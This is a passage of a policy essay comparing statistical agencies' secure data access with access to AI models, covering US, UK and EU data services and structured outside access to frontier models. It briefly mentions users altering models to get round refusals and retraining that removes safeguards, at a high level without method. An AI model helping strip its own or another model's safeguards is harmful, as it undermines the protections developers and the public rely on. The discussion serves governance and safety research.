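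If the insurer published the model's weights, it would pay for little beyond testing and hosting. Independent researchers could look for errors it had missed, and small clinics abroad could use the model without asking permission. But the tests would have to show that the model could withstand any future attack.

Before choosing between these tiers for a large model, the insurer should find out whether it needs a large model. A regression with ten coefficients might predict returns to hospital almost as well. Staff could check it in an afternoon and publish it for everyone.

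### What the United States is building

The main American project is the National Secure Data Service. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress asked the National Science Foundation (NSF) to test the service, and NCSES, part of the NSF, manages it. NCSES describes a plan with three layers: a website that helps people find data, tools and courses open to all, and a secure computing environment for approved researchers with approved projects. The service would therefore cover the first and third of the insurer's tiers, and the Urban Institute's server could add the second.

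The secure computing environment has been slow to arrive. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, won an award of almost $9 million in July 2024 for the project, according to America's DataHub's *Secure Compute Environment Testbed for a National Secure Data Service*. NORC was due to have a test version working by summer 2025 and to finish the contract in August 2026. America's DataHub's list of lessons from the project says that a late contract and a tight deadline for security approval left less time for other work.

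In a July 2026 summary, the National Secure Data Service (2026) still used the words "coming soon". According to *U.S. Federal Statistical System-Wide Resources*, features will appear gradually before version 1.0 launches in summer 2027. The features listed for that version include personal help with finding data, a dashboard of how people use government data, and tools and training. The list does not mention secure computing, so researchers may have to wait longer for that.

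The AI Action Plan of July 2025 made broader promises. It recommended secure computing environments at the NSF and the Department of Energy for AI work on restricted federal data, and a website to give the public and agencies access to that work. It also told the White House budget office to issue two overdue rules under the 2018 law. One covers grading datasets and expanding secure access. The other would create a presumption that statistical agencies can obtain data from the rest of the government unless a law forbids it.

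*Presumption of Data Access for Statistical Agencies and Units*, a budget office presentation by Rother, treats the presumption as a regulation still to be made. The American Statistical Association has recommended putting it into effect. The regulation would bring more records into statistical agencies, where confidentiality law is strict, but would not by itself give outside developers access to them.

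None of these documents settles whether a developer may train a model on the restricted records. The plan mentions only "AI use-cases", which could mean training a model, running an existing one on the data or searching a catalogue. The plan cannot override CIPSEA, so a model trained on data collected for statistics would still need a statistical purpose. The plans for the National Secure Data Service also do not say whether anyone could take a trained model out of the service. The service promises a chatbot "trained on high-quality government data", but the chatbot is for finding information, and its description does not suggest that it was trained on confidential records.

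In November 2025, an executive order establishing the Genesis Mission directed the Department of Energy to build a platform where researchers can train scientific AI models on federal datasets. This is the clearest American commitment to letting researchers train models on government data, but it is aimed mainly at science and engineering data, and the order leaves existing privacy and confidentiality law in place.

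Staffing may limit all of these methods more than technology does. *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026) found that all 13 principal statistical agencies had lost staff since January 2025, and that six had lost at least a third. The National Center for Education Statistics went from about 100 people to 12. Seven agencies were hiring again by mid-2026. A shared computing system can save each agency from building its own, but someone at the agency that owns the data still has to judge the project and check the results.

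### What Britain and the European Union are building

In April 2025 the UK government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, promised up to £600 million for a Health Data Research Service. It is meant to let researchers obtain national health data from one secure place instead of applying separately to many bodies. The government was still setting it up in early 2026.

The National Data Library, which the Labour Party promised before the 2024 election, is a broader plan to make public-sector data easier to use. In January 2025 the government accepted a recommendation to find at least five valuable public datasets that it could offer to AI researchers and companies. The recommendation does not give AI developers a right to confidential records.

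Neither announcement said when a model trained on health data could leave a secure environment, so British centres still have to rely on guidance such as GRAIMATTER's. A single point of access would also not have prevented the dispute over Foresight, which was about purpose, not security.

The European Union has gone further by passing a regulation on the European Health Data Space. It came into force in March 2025, and most of its rules on research will apply from March 2029. Each country will have a body that decides who may use health records held by hospitals, insurers and others. Companies as well as universities can apply, and the permitted research purposes include training and testing algorithms, including AI systems.

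Under these rules, the software company could ask for the insurer's records to build its warning model. The regulation forbids it from using them to set the price of private health insurance or to decide whom to insure. Patients can opt out. The access body normally has three months to decide on a complete application and may extend this by three more. It can also charge a fee.

Approved users must work in a secure processing environment, the EU's term for a restricted data centre, and may download only non-personal data. The regulation clearly allows developers to train a model inside the environment but is much less clear about when they may take it out. That appears to depend on whether the model passes the European Data Protection Board's test for anonymity. A company could spend a year training a model and then learn that the model cannot leave the environment.

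Under the regulation, a user who tries to re-identify people or takes personal data out of the environment can also be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is a stronger deterrent for a large company than the fine in American law, under which the person responsible can also be imprisoned.

### Outside access to frontier models

Developers of the most capable AI systems, often called frontier models, similarly choose whether to keep a model on their own servers or release its weights. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) recommended that developers let people use powerful models through a controlled service. The developer can then refuse dangerous uses and stop users from altering the model to get round the refusal. The insurer's fourth tier works the same way, but its purpose is to protect the people in the insurer's records, while Shevlane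 was mainly concerned with what users could do with the model.

Such a service can be too restrictive for people who study whether a model is safe. A 2023 paper by Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager examined what access outside researchers need. Some studies require only asking the model questions and reading its answers. But researchers have to be able to train a model to test whether further training can remove its safeguards, and they have to see its internal calculations to study how it reaches an answer. Bucknall and Trager proposed a research service that would offer more of this access without handing over the weights.

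Statistical agencies match the detail of the data they provide to the needs of each project. An AI developer could do the same by letting most researchers query a model, letting some train a copy on its servers, and admitting a few to a secure room to inspect the weights. Agencies also vet people once under common criteria. Several AI developers could share a single application, as 16 US statistical agencies and units do, so that researchers would not have to negotiate with each company. Logs would help to detect misuse, and a public register of approved projects would show whom the companies had admitted.

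#### Where the comparison fails

Disclosure review does not address models with dangerous abilities. Suppose a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, using knowledge from many published chemistry papers. It reveals nobody's record, so it could pass every test in the two sections on disclosure review and trained models. Differential privacy would not help either, because it does not hide what many training examples have in common. The developer needs to test the model's abilities separately, and somebody has to decide what level of danger is acceptable.

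Review before release is also harder for models than for data. Staff at a data centre can hold a table for weeks while they review it, but model users expect answers within seconds, so the developer has to rely mainly on automatic filters. A privacy budget can limit what thousands of answers together reveal about a patient, but there is no equivalent for dangerous knowledge, where one answer may be enough to cause harm.

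The Census Bureau gains or loses little if the economist finds that highways help small factories, but an AI company may lose customers if a researcher finds that its safeguards fail. The company could cite security to turn her down, delay her or object to publication, so someone other than the developer should approve researchers and hear appeals. Developers would still need some right to check a paper before publication, because they have legitimate secrets, including the model's design and details of attacks that still work. Statistical agencies offer a good precedent for keeping that check narrow, since their reviewers look for confidential information and do not judge whether the findings are welcome.

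Commercial users raise the opposite concern, that a company asking to study a rival's model may want to copy it. Statistical agencies have less experience with such applicants, because their centres mostly serve academic and government researchers, and the Census Bureau requires every project to benefit the Bureau's own work. A developer could similarly ask that projects benefit the public, but it would have to define that benefit and check that applicants delivered it.

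Computing is also more expensive, because testing or retraining a frontier model can take many processors for days. A developer that supplies them free gains influence over which questions researchers ask, but if researchers have to pay, only wealthy institutions can take part. A public fund could avoid both problems, though it would have to choose among applicants.

Finally, the agencies' system is backed by law. Congress requires the common application process, and researchers who disclose records can go to prison. No general US law requires AI developers to consider outside researchers' requests. If a researcher breaks the terms of access, the developer can usually do little more than close her account or sue. The EU's Digital Services Act does require very large online platforms and search engines to give vetted researchers access to internal data for studying certain risks to society,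 but it does not entitle researchers to the weights of a frontier model.
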